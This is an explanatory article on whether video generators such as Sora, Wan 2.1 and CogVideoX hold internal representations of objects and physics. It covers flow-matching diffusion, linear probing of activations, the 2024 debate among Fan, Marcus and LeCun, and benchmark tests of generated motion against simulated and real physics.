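# Do video generators represent objects and physics internally, and at separate levels?

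## How video generators work, and what a level of representation could be

A video generator is a machine-learning model that produces footage from a text prompt, a still image or both. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of video without programming in the laws of mechanics. A ball in generated footage usually keeps its shape, rolls in a straight line and reappears after passing behind a box, but sometimes it splits in two or hangs in the air. The model may hold an internal record of the ball and its motion but sometimes fail to reflect it in the footage, or it may only reproduce what footage of balls tends to look like.

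A hand-written simulator keeps surface colours, the list of objects, their velocities and the layout of the room in separate parts of the program. A network that learned from video may or may not separate them, and researchers have to look inside it to find out. Most of this research dates from 2026 and concerns diffusion transformers, networks that start from random noise and remove it in many steps until a video is left. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented Sora, which has this design. But the evidence about internal representations comes from models whose weights anyone can download, such as Wan 2.1, CogVideoX and Open-Sora.

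### One clip's path through the model

For *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) used a physics simulator to make 200 clips of rolling balls, so they knew every ball's speed exactly. A clip might show a ball about 20 cm across rolling over a wooden floor at 8 cm per second, filmed from above for a little over three seconds. They ran the clips through three video generators, including Wan 2.1, which consists of an autoencoder, a transformer and a text encoder that turns the prompt into numbers (*Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation*, 2025).

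The autoencoder (a variational autoencoder, or VAE) is a separate network that compresses video and restores it. It shrinks the picture by a factor of 8 in height and in width, and merges every four frames into one, except for the first frame, which it encodes alone. A clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels becomes 21 latent frames of 60 by 104 positions each. The generator works only on this compressed clip, called the latent, until the very end. Each latent frame after the first covers a sixth of a second, in which the ball moves about 1.3 cm, so the latent already contains some trace of motion before the transformer processes it.

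The model then cuts each latent frame into patches of two by two positions and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. That gives 30 × 52 = 1,560 tokens per latent frame and 32,760 for the clip. Even a disk one and a half times the size of the ball covers only 1 to 2% of the tokens.

Training works by spoiling the latent and having the network undo the damage. Write Z₀ for a latent of pure random noise and Z₁ for the clean latent of the rolling ball. For any t between 0 and 1, the training procedure forms the mixture

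Z_t = (1 − t) Z₀ + t Z₁.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to ball at the constant rate Z₁ − Z₀. The network receives Z_t, t and the prompt, and training adjusts it until its output comes close to that rate. This method is called flow matching, and the rate is called a velocity. Here, velocity means how fast the numbers in the latent change as noise gives way to picture, not how fast the ball rolls.

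Generation puts the trained network to work without any clip to start from. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, write the process as

dZ/dt = v(Z, t).

The direction and speed at which the latent should change depend only on its current state, how far the process has come, and the prompt, which the formula leaves out. The sampler starts with random noise at t = 0 and takes a small step, Z_new = Z + Δt · v(Z, t). The network then computes a new v, and the sampler steps again. Papers differ on the direction of t, and several put the clean video at t = 0. Referring instead to the noise level, meaning how much noise remains, avoids the confusion.

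Each prediction of v takes a full pass through the transformer. The 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 has 40 blocks in sequence. Within a block, an operation called attention lets every token take in information from every other token in the clip, and a small network then reworks each token separately. Because attention works both forward and backward in time, the model revises the beginning and end of the roll together instead of generating one frame after another. The vectors that leave a block are its activations, and a final layer turns those from the last block into the predicted v.

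At every step this prediction implies a picture of the finished video. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, compute it by moving from the current latent all the way to the end in one stride, which in the notation above is

clean estimate = Z_t + (1 − t) · v(Z_t, t).

Suppose one number in the latent has a noise value of −0.8 and a clean value of 0.4, and the process is at t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.5, and the true rate is 1.2. If the network predicts a rate of 1.0, its estimate of the clean value is −0.5 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.25, below the true 0.4. The sampler takes only a small step toward this estimate. With Δt = 0.02, it moves from −0.5 to −0.48, and the network predicts the rate again from there.

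A very noisy latent is compatible with many videos, and the training objective pulls the model's prediction towards an average of them. An early estimate of the clean latent can therefore show an object faintly in several places, as Wang and colleagues saw when they decoded such estimates into pictures. As the noise falls, fewer videos remain compatible with the latent. Once the noise is gone, the autoencoder's decoder expands the latent into 81 frames.

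### What a level could be

"Level" in this literature can refer to depth in the network, to the noise level during generation, or to position among the tokens. Depth runs from block 1 to block 40 within one pass. Noise level runs from pure static to finished latent over the series of passes. Token position identifies which patch of the picture and which moment of the clip a vector represents. People confuse noise level with token position because both involve a kind of time, but the tokens for the ball's final second exist from the first denoising step.

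These axes form a grid because every step sends every token through every block. An order along one axis therefore doesn't determine the order along the other two. For example, a generator might fix a ball's path during its first ten steps and add the grain of the floor during its last ten. Motion would then come before texture along the noise axis, but blocks 5 and 35 might carry the same amount of information about motion at each of those steps. A network might also work from background to objects as depth increases and repeat this at every step, so that neither comes first over the course of generation.

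Real models show such mismatches between depth and noise level. Kneifl and colleagues could read physical quantities from Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 with rather similar success at nearly all depths. Across noise levels, the readout worked best in the first two models when the latent was still mostly noise, but in Open-Sora when it was much cleaner. Looking only at depth would therefore have suggested no levels, even though looking only at noise would have suggested a clear sequence that differed between models.

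Motion and appearance might both be present everywhere in the model, even if each is easiest to read from the activations in a different place. To show convincingly that they occupy separate levels, researchers would also need to find one place where changing the activations changes where the ball goes but not its colour, and another where it changes only the colour.

### Three hypotheses about what is inside

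The hypothesis that attributes the least to a generator is that it predicts only appearance. On this view, it has learned which patches of video tend to border and follow one another, and it continues a rolling ball's motion the way similar-looking balls moved in the training set. The physics-engine hypothesis, at the other extreme, is that the model keeps an entry for each object, with a few numbers for position, velocity and size, and updates all entries by general rules. For example, an object's new position equals its old position plus velocity times elapsed time, whatever the object is. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from cognitive science, where some researchers explain how people expect objects to fall and collide by an "intuitive physics engine" in the mind, and others by a collection of rules of thumb.

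The hypothesis of distributed, task-specific information lies between the two. Under this hypothesis, the activations carry information such as speed and direction, but it is spread over many dimensions, perhaps in one form for continuing a trajectory and another for detecting an impossible event. There is no single representation of the ball that every computation uses.

| Test | Appearance alone | Distributed, task-specific | Physics engine |
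|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a ball faster than any in training | Motion drifts back to familiar speeds | Correct near familiar cases, unreliable beyond | Correct, since the rule has no favourite speeds |
| Read the ball's speed from activations | Little more than the latent already yields | Possible, with information spread over many dimensions | Possible from a few numbers tied to the ball |
| Reuse in one task the speed code found in another | Fails | Mostly fails | Works |
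| Overwrite the ball's internal speed | No coherent effect on its path | Takes many coordinated changes, with patchy effects | The whole later path changes, collisions included |

The pure appearance hypothesis is weaker than it sounds. A model that puts the ball in the right spot in frame 60 must have carried something equivalent to its speed from the early frames, because the right spot depends on it. The hypothesis could still be true if this information is tied to familiar scenes. Evidence against that would be a readout of speed that still works when the ball is replaced with a can, or generated motion that stays correct at speeds no training clip contained.

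Joseph and colleagues divide the physics-engine hypothesis into five testable assumptions: the model derives acceleration from velocity; it stores motion as horizontal and vertical components; different tasks share the same motion variables; each variable takes up few dimensions; and each object's state sits in particular patches. The first two matter far less than sharing and compactness, because a system without reusable variables would hardly count as a physics engine. The first is doubtful because a simulator computes velocity from acceleration, and only an observer of video works in the other direction. The second is a convention, since an engine could equally well store speed and heading. A model that failed both of these checks would therefore be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

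Failed videos alone do not refute the physics-engine hypothesis, because a model could keep a clean state for each object but apply a slightly wrong rule to it, or lose the state before it reaches the pixels. Successful videos do not confirm it either if the training set contained similar ones. The hypothesis's riskiest prediction concerns the table's last test. Passing that test would also be the best evidence against the distributed view, which is otherwise hard to refute because almost any untidy result fits it. Joseph and colleagues note that several reviews of the human case treat physics engines and rules of thumb as ends of a continuum. A generator may well fall somewhere along it, and at different points for, say, rolling and collisions.

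### Reading activations with a linear probe

The standard tool for examining a model's internal representations is the linear probe, a simple predictor that researchers train on the model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. The probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get its prediction. To probe for speed, researchers run clips of objects moving at known speeds through the generator, record the activations at a chosen block and noise level, and fit the weights and constant to predict the speeds. They then test the probe on clips they didn't use for fitting.

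Suppose an activation vector had only two numbers, and fitting produced the rule speed = 2 × first number − second number + 3. The rule might give these results on four held-out clips.

| Held-out clip | First number | Second number | Predicted speed (cm/s) | True speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| C | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| D | 4.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

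The usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always answering with the mean. Each of the four predictions misses by 0.5, so the squared errors add up to 1. The mean true speed is 7, and always answering 7 would give squared errors of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. R² is therefore 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. A perfect probe scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. A probe that got the order backwards and answered 10, 8, 6 and 4 would score −3. A negative score means that the probe does worse than always answering with the mean.

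Real vectors have thousands of numbers (5,120 per token in Wan 2.2, according to Wang and colleagues), so a probe fitted on only about 160 clips could match any set of speeds by chance. Testing the probe on held-out clips exposes such a match. Kneifl and colleagues also used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so makes chance matches less likely. They rotated the 200 clips through five train-and-test splits and kept all frames of a clip on the same side of each split.

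With signal and noise in equal parts, their probe on the tokens around the ball read the ball's speed from Wan 2.1's activations with an R² of 0.98, averaged over ten blocks. The same kind of probe on the model's input, the noisy latent together with a clean first frame, reached about 0.84 at the same tokens, so most of the readable speed was there before the first block. The gap was much wider when they averaged over all tokens in the picture, with 0.78 from the activations and about 0.25 from the input. The transformer evidently makes speed easier to read, but how much easier depends a good deal on which tokens the probe uses.

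A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can read it, but the model may not use it. Suppose no later block uses either of the two numbers in the example above. The probe would still score 0.95, but setting both numbers to zero would not change the video. To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and check how the video changes.

A probe can also construct a quantity that the model never represents. If the activations hold the ball's horizontal position at the start and end of the clip, a linear probe can subtract one from the other to compute horizontal velocity, even though the model may represent only positions. A low score is just as ambiguous. Speed is the absolute value of that difference, which no weighted sum of the positions can produce when half the balls roll left and half roll right. The probe would therefore score close to zero even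 though the activations fully determine the speed. In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) likewise argues that a probe's score measures what a particular readout can extract and doesn't establish what the model contains or uses. What formal controls can add is disputed.

### Encoders and generators

Much of the early evidence about physics inside video models comes from video encoders, which turn existing video into internal features but don't generate video. Joseph and colleagues studied two families of encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 learns by hiding parts of a clip and predicting the features of the missing parts. VideoMAE-v2 hides most of the clip and learns to fill in the missing pixels. After training, its developers discard the part that fills in the pixels. In both cases, the remaining network processes a clean clip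 once and produces one set of activations per block.

An encoder is easier to study than a generator because its representation is more definite. In a run of 50 steps, each at a different noise level, the 40 blocks of Wan 2.1 would produce about 65 million token vectors for a single clip. Joseph and colleagues said they chose encoders because generators spread their computation over many steps.

To test a probe, researchers also need clips whose physics they know, but a generator has no stored internal state for a clip it did not make. Esmati and colleagues run the sampler backwards, from the clean latent of a real video to the noise that would have produced it, and record the activations on the way. Kneifl and colleagues instead add random noise to the latent and run one pass. Esmati and colleagues object that random noise puts the model in a state it would never have passed through while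 generating that video. They are right, and Kneifl and colleagues concede the point, but the model was trained on latents noised in this way. The backward run, meanwhile, only approximates the path it is meant to retrace. Neither method records the model while it generates a new video, so a finding that holds under both is stronger evidence than a finding under one.

One advantage of generators over encoders is that researchers can see the effect of changing a generator's activations in the video it produces, such as whether a ball reverses direction. When they change an encoder's activations, they can only check whether a probe or other readout gives a different answer.

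Results from encoders may not carry over to generators, or vice versa. Encoders receive clean video, while generators process noisy latents in most of their passes. V-JEPA 2's training lets it drop details that do not help prediction, but a generator's last blocks must produce values for every patch, including details such as wood grain. The two kinds of model might well store a ball's motion at different depths or in different forms. Joseph and colleagues make a similar caveat about their own findings, noting that diffusion models may represent physics differently.

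## What the first observers inferred from Sora's videos

OpenAI presented Sora on 15 February 2024, about two years before most of the research on video generators' activations. Hardly anyone outside the company could run the model, let alone examine its internals. The public had about eight minutes of footage, from which well-known researchers drew opposite conclusions about what the network had learned.

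### OpenAI's claims and admissions

In its technical report on Sora, OpenAI listed several abilities it called emergent. When the camera moves and turns, people and scenery move consistently through three-dimensional space. People, animals and objects often persist while they are hidden or out of frame. A painter's strokes stay on the canvas, and a man eating a burger leaves bite marks in it. A prompt that mentions Minecraft produces footage of the game, including a player moving around in it. According to OpenAI, Sora has no built-in component for objects or 3D space, and these abilities came purely from scale.

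To show the effect of scale, the report compares samples generated from the same inputs and random seeds at successive stages of training. The later samples are much better, but the report includes no count, at any stage, of how often objects persist after being hidden. The comparison is therefore better evidence that scale improves picture quality than that it improves object permanence.

OpenAI also admitted that Sora doesn't model shattering glass accurately, that long videos become incoherent, and that objects appear out of nowhere. It listed eating as both a success and a failure, since the burger gets its bite marks but food in other clips does not always change as it should. The launch page warned that a bitten cookie might show no bite mark, according to TechFinitive's *What is Sora?*. The same page still claimed that the model understands how the things in a prompt "exist in the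 physical world".

The later quarrel came partly from the word "simulator" in the report's title. Simulating a bite of a burger can mean producing footage that looks like a bite, or it can mean keeping a record of the burger, removing a piece from the record and drawing what remains. The abilities OpenAI described are all simulation in the first sense, because they concern what viewers see. The company evaluated Sora only qualitatively, withheld the details of the model and did not release its weights. Its report contains no measurements of activations, so it offers no direct evidence about what the network represents internally.

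### Fan's "data-driven physics engine"

Jim Fan, an AI researcher at the chip maker Nvidia, went further than OpenAI. In posts reproduced in Envisioning's *The Simulation Issue* (2024), he called Sora a "data-driven physics engine" and based his case on a clip of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee. He described the clip as if a graphics program had made it, with a simulator that creates two 3D models of ships, animates them so that they avoid each other, computes the flow of the coffee and its foam, and blurs the picture the way a lens does with small objects. He wrote that the engine applies the physical rules viewers expect, even though no such scene exists.

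Each of these observations has a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a photorealistic close-up, and real close-ups of coffee cups have that blur. The ships may keep their shape because the model holds something like a 3D object, or because it has learned how ships look from neighbouring angles. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the cup's rim emerges from the waves after the camera has moved it out of the frame. A stored 3D scene should have prevented this error.

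Fan could have roughly checked his claim about the fluid. When gravity drives the motion, the time a ship takes to rock back and forth grows with the square root of its length, so a ship a thousand times shorter than a real one should rock about 32 times as fast. If the ships in the cup rock as slowly as full-sized ones, the fluid is moving like an ocean rather than like liquid in a cup. Fan's posts contain no such measurement, only his impression that the motion looked right.

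Fan later clarified his claim, writing that Sora is a single diffusion transformer that learns a physics engine "implicitly in the neural parameters" from massive amounts of video. This is much weaker than the physics-engine hypothesis. Fan did not specify variables for each object or rules for updating them, and by his wording almost any network that produces convincing water would qualify. His claim is therefore hard to refute, but it reveals little about how the network works.

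### The game-engine rumour

Fan had also guessed that Sora's training data included many clips rendered with Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games, adding, "It has to be!" Others wondered whether a game engine was part of Sora itself. The venture capital firm a16z advertised a podcast episode by asking whether "explicit 3D modeling techniques or game engines" were at play (Midha and Ermon (2024), in *Beyond Uncanny Valley*).

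OpenAI's report describes only a diffusion transformer, and Fan's clarification says that Sora does not call Unreal Engine while it runs. In Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*, the computer scientist Ruslan Salakhutdinov called the method "a brute-force approach". If Sora did run an engine while generating, its videos would owe their physics to rules that programmers wrote, and there would be little to explain about the network.

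The report leaves open whether the training data included rendered clips. Sora's Minecraft footage makes it very likely that OpenAI trained on recordings of at least one game, but it isn't evidence for a large supply of custom-made Unreal clips. The answer would also matter less than the rumour suggested, because a rendered clip contains only pictures, not the positions and velocities that the engine stores for each object. The network would still have to infer any physical variables, just as it would from a phone video. Rendered clips might make this easier by providing cleaner and more varied examples, or the model might learn from them only what games look like.

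### Marcus on looks and workings

The day after Sora's debut, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Sora's Surreal Physics*, an essay on mistakes he found in the same footage. A chair floats in the air and changes shape. A man in a tan shirt walks behind a man in a blue shirt, the camera pans around, and the man in tan is gone. Wolf pups appear and disappear. A vehicle drives over pipes that seem to lie flat on the ground, and a few seconds later the pipes form a stack several feet high.

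Marcus considers stable representations of things that persist over time the most central part of any model of the world. He notes that infants have some grasp of object permanence by four or five months, while Sora lacks it even after training on huge amounts of data. He concludes that Sora models "how images change over time" and not what entities do. His follow-up, *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, contrasts Sora with a real physics engine, which takes a list of objects and their locations, computes how they change and then draws a view of the result. He writes that Sora is at best a semi-reliable guide to how the world looks, and that its output follows image prediction whenever that conflicts with physics.

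Marcus's examples are good evidence against an engine in his sense. A program with an entry for the man in tan would keep that entry while the other man blocked the view, so the man in tan should reappear. The examples are much weaker evidence that Sora "knows only about pixels". Under the distributed hypothesis, a network could track hidden people most of the time and occasionally lose them. Marcus infers what the network contains partly from its training task, but predicting images well may require information about objects.

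Marcus also predicted that many of these errors would be hard to fix. He argued that they must come from the way the system reconstructs reality, since they do not occur in the training videos, and that more data therefore won't help. That last step doesn't follow, because training pushes a model away from outputs that do not resemble its data, so further training should work against errors that real footage never contains. It may still fail to remove them. When OpenAI released a new version later in 2024, Marcus reported that objects still vanished. His evidence was second-hand, from press coverage of a test by the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, but Brownlee did not work for OpenAI.

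Some commentators replied that people don't compute exact physics either, but rely on a "folk physics" of rough expectations, and that people's dreams are less realistic than Sora's clips. They are right that a system can make physical mistakes and still have some internal model. But their reply fits some of Marcus's examples better than others. A person might misjudge how a chair would tumble, but wouldn't expect a man to stop existing when someone stands in front of him.

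### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that realistic videos do not show that a system understands the physical world, an objection that would apply even if Sora's videos had no errors. There are very many plausible videos for any prompt, and a generator "merely needs to produce *one* sample to succeed" (post quoted in VIVE's *Sora's Spark in the World Models Debate*, 2024).

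Given the prompt "a glass falls off a table", a video generator can show a thick or thin glass landing on wood or stone, then bouncing, cracking or shattering. Viewers will accept whichever ending it produces best. A prediction about a particular glass and floor, however, has to match what actually happens. LeCun's point therefore applies fully to videos made from text alone, but much less to a test that supplies the opening frames of a real event and compares the generated continuation with what happened.

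LeCun also objected to the approach as a matter of engineering. Generating pixels in order to model the world for action is "wasteful and doomed to failure", he wrote, according to Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Video-Generating AI Is “Doomed to Failure,” Says Meta’s Top AI Scientist*. He argued that a text model can assign a probability to each possible next symbol because the set of symbols is limited. Video has far too many possible continuations for that, and most of their details, such as the exact pattern of foam on a wave, are useless for deciding what to do. Meta had unveiled his alternative, V-JEPA (the predecessor of the encoder V-JEPA 2), at almost the same time as Sora. V-JEPA predicts features instead of pixels, so it can leave out such details. LeCun therefore had a competing product to defend, although this doesn't make his argument wrong.

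In a reply to his own post, he narrowed the claim and said that generating pixels is fine if the purpose is to make videos. The narrower claim is about efficiency and doesn't settle what the network represents, because a method could waste most of its computation on foam and still learn usable information about the ship.

LeCun also has a specific definition of "world model". In a 2026 talk that Brown University (2026) reported on, he said such a model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. Sora as presented in 2024 took prompts, images and videos but had no separate input for an action, so its design did not meet this definition, whatever its activations contained. Fan used "world model" to mean a learnable simulator, and Marcus required stable representations of entities and the ability to reason over them. The three could have agreed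 on every fact about Sora and still have disagreed about whether it was a world model.

### Why the clips could not decide it

A ball that rolls at 10 cm per second behind a box 20 cm wide should reappear after two seconds. A network could get this right by storing the ball's position and velocity and updating them until the ball reaches the far edge. Another network could have learned how many frames balls stay hidden, given how many frames they take to cross the visible floor, and could copy the ball's colour from the tokens before the box to those after it. The second network would not need to track the ball's position while it is hidden, because attention gives the later tokens direct access to the earlier ones. Both networks could produce exactly the same clip, so a viewer could not tell them apart by watching it, however closely.

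Generating a ball that moves faster than any in the training data might show whether Sora had learned physical laws or was imitating similar training videos. But observers outside OpenAI didn't know what Sora was trained on, so they couldn't tell which speeds were new to it. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* later avoided this problem by training generators on simulated collisions, where the speeds were known.

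Errors are just as ambiguous. The man in the tan shirt may have vanished because no activation carried any information about him once he was hidden. Or the activations may have carried that information without it affecting the tokens for later frames. Or the early sampling steps, when the latent was still mostly noise, may have produced a picture without him, which later steps then refined. All three would make him disappear, but only the first supports the conclusion that Sora has no representation of hidden people.

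The selection of clips made them even weaker evidence. Suppose a model gets a certain scene right in 10% of attempts, and its developer generates 30 videos and publishes the best. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. For a model that gets the scene right in 90% of attempts, the chance is practically 100%. A flawless clip should therefore raise the odds that the model is the better of the two by a factor of only about 1.04. If the developer had made a single attempt and published it however it turned out, a flawless clip would have raised those odds by a factor of 9.

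OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts it made for each video. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted videos made from prompts the public had sent in. This was a fairer test, but the company could still choose which requests to use and which attempts to post. OpenAI also chose the clips that illustrated typical mistakes on its launch page, so they don't show how often those mistakes happen.

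### What OpenAI claimed for Sora 2

OpenAI was speaking more openly about the inside of its models by the time it released Sora 2 in 2025. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, said that language models have to develop an internal representation of how the world functions in order to predict text well, and that the same happens with video models. He reported, without giving figures, that object permanence began to emerge in the original Sora once training passed a certain amount of computation, and that generated videos follow the laws of physics more closely as computation increases further.

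Peebles attributed object permanence to attention. Attention explains how a ball can look the same before and after it passes behind a box, but the network could copy the ball's appearance from the earlier frames to the later ones without representing the ball while it is hidden.

Peebles's best example was a missed basketball shot. When asked for a player making a free throw, an older model tends to make the ball drift into the hoop even if the throw is bad, because the prompt describes a basket. In Sora 2, he said, the ball usually bounces off the backboard. He calls this an "agent failure" rather than a model failure, meaning the simulated player missed but the simulation worked.

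This is better evidence than a beautiful clip, because the video mostly follows physics when physics and the prompt conflict. But recordings of basketball games contain many missed shots that bounce off the backboard, so a model that had learned only what misses look like would also produce the rebound. Describing the player as an agent further assumes that the network represents a player with a goal, which the video can't confirm. It also lets a developer blame almost any departure from the prompt on the simulated player, as long as the motion looks natural. Peebles himself was cautious about the physics, and expected that the models would need another large jump in quality before anyone could run scientific experiments in them.

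The 2024 interpretations of Sora have lasted longer than the model itself. In February 2026 the newsletter writer Jesus Rodriguez was still describing video models as "Data-Driven Physics Engines". That July, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) warned in *Thinking in Video* that convincing videos may reflect memorised appearances instead of causal understanding. Meanwhile, researchers who wanted firmer evidence had begun giving generators the start of an event with a known outcome.

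## Tests of generated motion against known physics

Researchers can give a generator one or more opening frames of an event, often with a short description, and let it produce the rest. Software then measures where the objects go. The correct answer comes from a physics simulator or from footage of the real event. Simulators provide exact positions and as many clips as researchers need, but the clips often look artificial. Real footage looks more like the videos that generators are trained on, but researchers have to estimate positions from pixels, and two takes of the same event never match exactly.

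A single frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. A test that supplies only one frame therefore has to start with objects at rest, describe the motion in words, or accept several continuations as correct.

### Speeds that no training clip contained

For *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion transformers from scratch on simulated clips, so they knew every speed and size the models had seen. Separate models learned from clips of a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying in a parabola. The simulated world was 10 units wide, and the balls in the training clips had radii of 0.7 to 1.5 units and moved at 1 to 4 units per second. The tests added smaller and larger balls (radii of 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0 units) and slower and faster ones (0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6.0 units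 per second).

Each clip has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The model receives the first three, which are enough to determine the speed, and generates the other 29. Software then finds the ball's centre in each frame and calculates its speed from the change in position between frames. The error is the average difference between this speed and the simulator's. Even the simulator's own clips have a small error, because the software doesn't locate the ball perfectly.

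| Source of the constant-speed clips | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Generator with 90 million parameters | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Generator with 310 million parameters | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, after further training on these clips | 0.051 | 0.908 |

A slow ball that stays in view for the whole clip moves for 2.9 seconds after the three given frames. If its generated speed is off by 0.012 throughout, the ball ends up 0.035 units from its correct position, less than half a pixel in a picture 128 pixels wide. If the speed is off by 0.427, the ball ends up 1.24 units away, about an eighth of the picture's width.

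Larger models and more clips reduced the error almost to the limit of measurement within the training range, but made no consistent difference outside it. As the training set for the 90-million-parameter model grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to 3 million clips, its error outside the range went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358. In the collision tests, giving the model the balls' initial state as numbers or as text increased the error outside the range. Compressing and restoring a clip with the autoencoder produced an error of only about 0.01, so the autoencoder does not explain the larger errors.

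Kang and colleagues also trained a model only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then tested it on balls moving at speeds in between. The balls tended to speed up or slow down towards the speeds from training. When the researchers narrowed the gap, or included some of the missing speeds without increasing the total number of clips, the model got most of the remaining speeds right. In collisions, errors were similarly small for pairs of speeds that lay between trained pairs, but large for pairs beyond them.

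A physics engine would have handled all of these speeds equally well, so these models had not learned a general rule of motion. But they did more than store clips, because they filled moderate gaps correctly.

### Copying the nearest training case

The researchers think the models imitate the most similar training example when they face conditions outside their training data. They trained one model on clips of balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another on the same clips plus mirror images, in which the balls move left. They then tested both models on slower balls, moving right at 1.0 to 2.5. The first model kept the balls moving right but made them too fast, while the second sometimes made a ball turn around and move left.

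The reversal shows that the mirrored clips influenced the model, but copying the nearest case doesn't fully explain it. For a ball moving right at 1.0, the nearest rightward training velocity differs by 1.5 and the nearest leftward one by 3.5, so a model that picked the nearest velocity would never reverse the ball. In the earlier constant-speed tests, always copying the nearest trained speed would have given an average error of about 0.6 to 0.7, assuming the tests covered the new speeds and sizes evenly. The models trained from scratch had smaller errors, so they seem to have moved only part of the way towards familiar cases.

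Kang and colleagues tested what makes a training case "near" by varying which attributes matched the training data. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 test cases, the model kept the colour and changed the shape to match, so the red square turned into a ball immediately after the opening frames and the blue ball turned into a square. Tests of other attribute pairs produced an overall order in which colour had priority over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

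The most direct test of the physics-engine hypothesis put colour and velocity in conflict. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, a model made slow blue balls move much faster than they had in the opening frames. Speeds stayed accurate in a control with only red balls, so the conflict with colour caused the change. A physics engine would ignore colour when updating a ball's position.

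Still, the training data made this mistake easy to learn. Every blue ball was fast, so a model could infer speed from colour without increasing its training error. Internet video shows blue objects at all speeds, so this shortcut would work far less well for a generator trained on it. The ranking of priorities is also not absolute. When the researchers tested many intermediate values, models combined sizes and speeds in new ways quite well, and size overrode speed mainly at the extremes.

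The researchers suspect that the order reflects how many pixels each change affects. Recolouring a ball changes its whole surface, while turning it into a square changes only the edges and corners. They tested this with balls and rings, where changing the shape affects many more pixels. Colour then no longer took priority over shape, and a red ring could become either a red ball or a blue ring. This supports their explanation and suggests that similarity in the models depends more on appearance than on physical properties.

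### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. Kang and colleagues tested this with a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing, and ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed physical laws.

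After training on six combinations, the largest model (456 million parameters) produced abnormal videos in 67% of the new scenes. The rate fell to 18% with 30 combinations and to 10% with 60. A model with 90 million parameters had a rate of 24% even with all 60. The remaining failures included vanishing balls, bars that broke and mended, and a jar floating in mid-air.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of combinations matters more than the quantity of data. That may well be right, but this experiment can't separate the two. Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so going from 6 to 60 combinations also meant ten times as many clips.

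### Whether toy models speak for large generators

Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch, which kept unknown footage from influencing the results. But when a model is trained only on speeds of 1 to 4, little in its training favors a rule that also holds at 6.

They did include one model already trained broadly on internet video, Stable Video Diffusion. After further training on the constant-speed clips, its error outside the range was 0.908, more than twice that of the 90-million-parameter model. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining doesn't solve the problem. But Stable Video Diffusion's error within the range was also more than three times the other model's, so it had not adapted well to the task. The extra training may also have trained it to generate balls only at speeds of 1 to 4. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how Stable Video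 Diffusion would have continued a fast ball in a natural scene before that training.

The results show that a diffusion transformer doesn't automatically learn a general law of motion when its training data cover a narrow range. The experiment with missing speeds may be more relevant to large generators, because internet video contains balls at so many speeds that most everyday tests fall between cases the model has seen. A large generator could therefore do well on these tests without having learned a general law.

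### Real events: Physics-IQ

Tests on real footage avoid the artificial look of simulated balls. For the Physics-IQ benchmark, presented in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 events involving solids, liquids, light, heat and magnetism, such as a rubber duck interrupting a falling row of dominoes. They filmed each event twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. Models that accept video received up to the first three seconds, while others, including Sora, received only the last frame of that opening. All but one model also received a description of the scene, and each had to generate the remaining five seconds.

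Software marks the pixels where something moves in the real and generated videos, then divides the area marked in both by the area marked in either. If each video has 100 marked pixels and they share 50, the result is 50/150, or one third, so scores drop quickly even when the motion is roughly right. Three measures of this kind capture where motion happens, when it happens and how much of it there is. A fourth compares the pixels directly. The combined score is scaled so that a second take of the same real event would get 100.

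The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 with several input frames and 20.3 with one. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and Sora 10.0. Some continuations were good, such as VideoPoet's video of paint smearing across glass. But when a burning match went into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 added a candle, which the match then lit.

Motamed and colleagues also measured realism by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that can process video, pairs of one real and one generated clip and asking it to pick the generated one. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere. By this measure Sora's videos were the most realistic, but its physics score was the lowest. Across the eight models, the correlation between realism and physics scores was −0.46 and not statistically significant.

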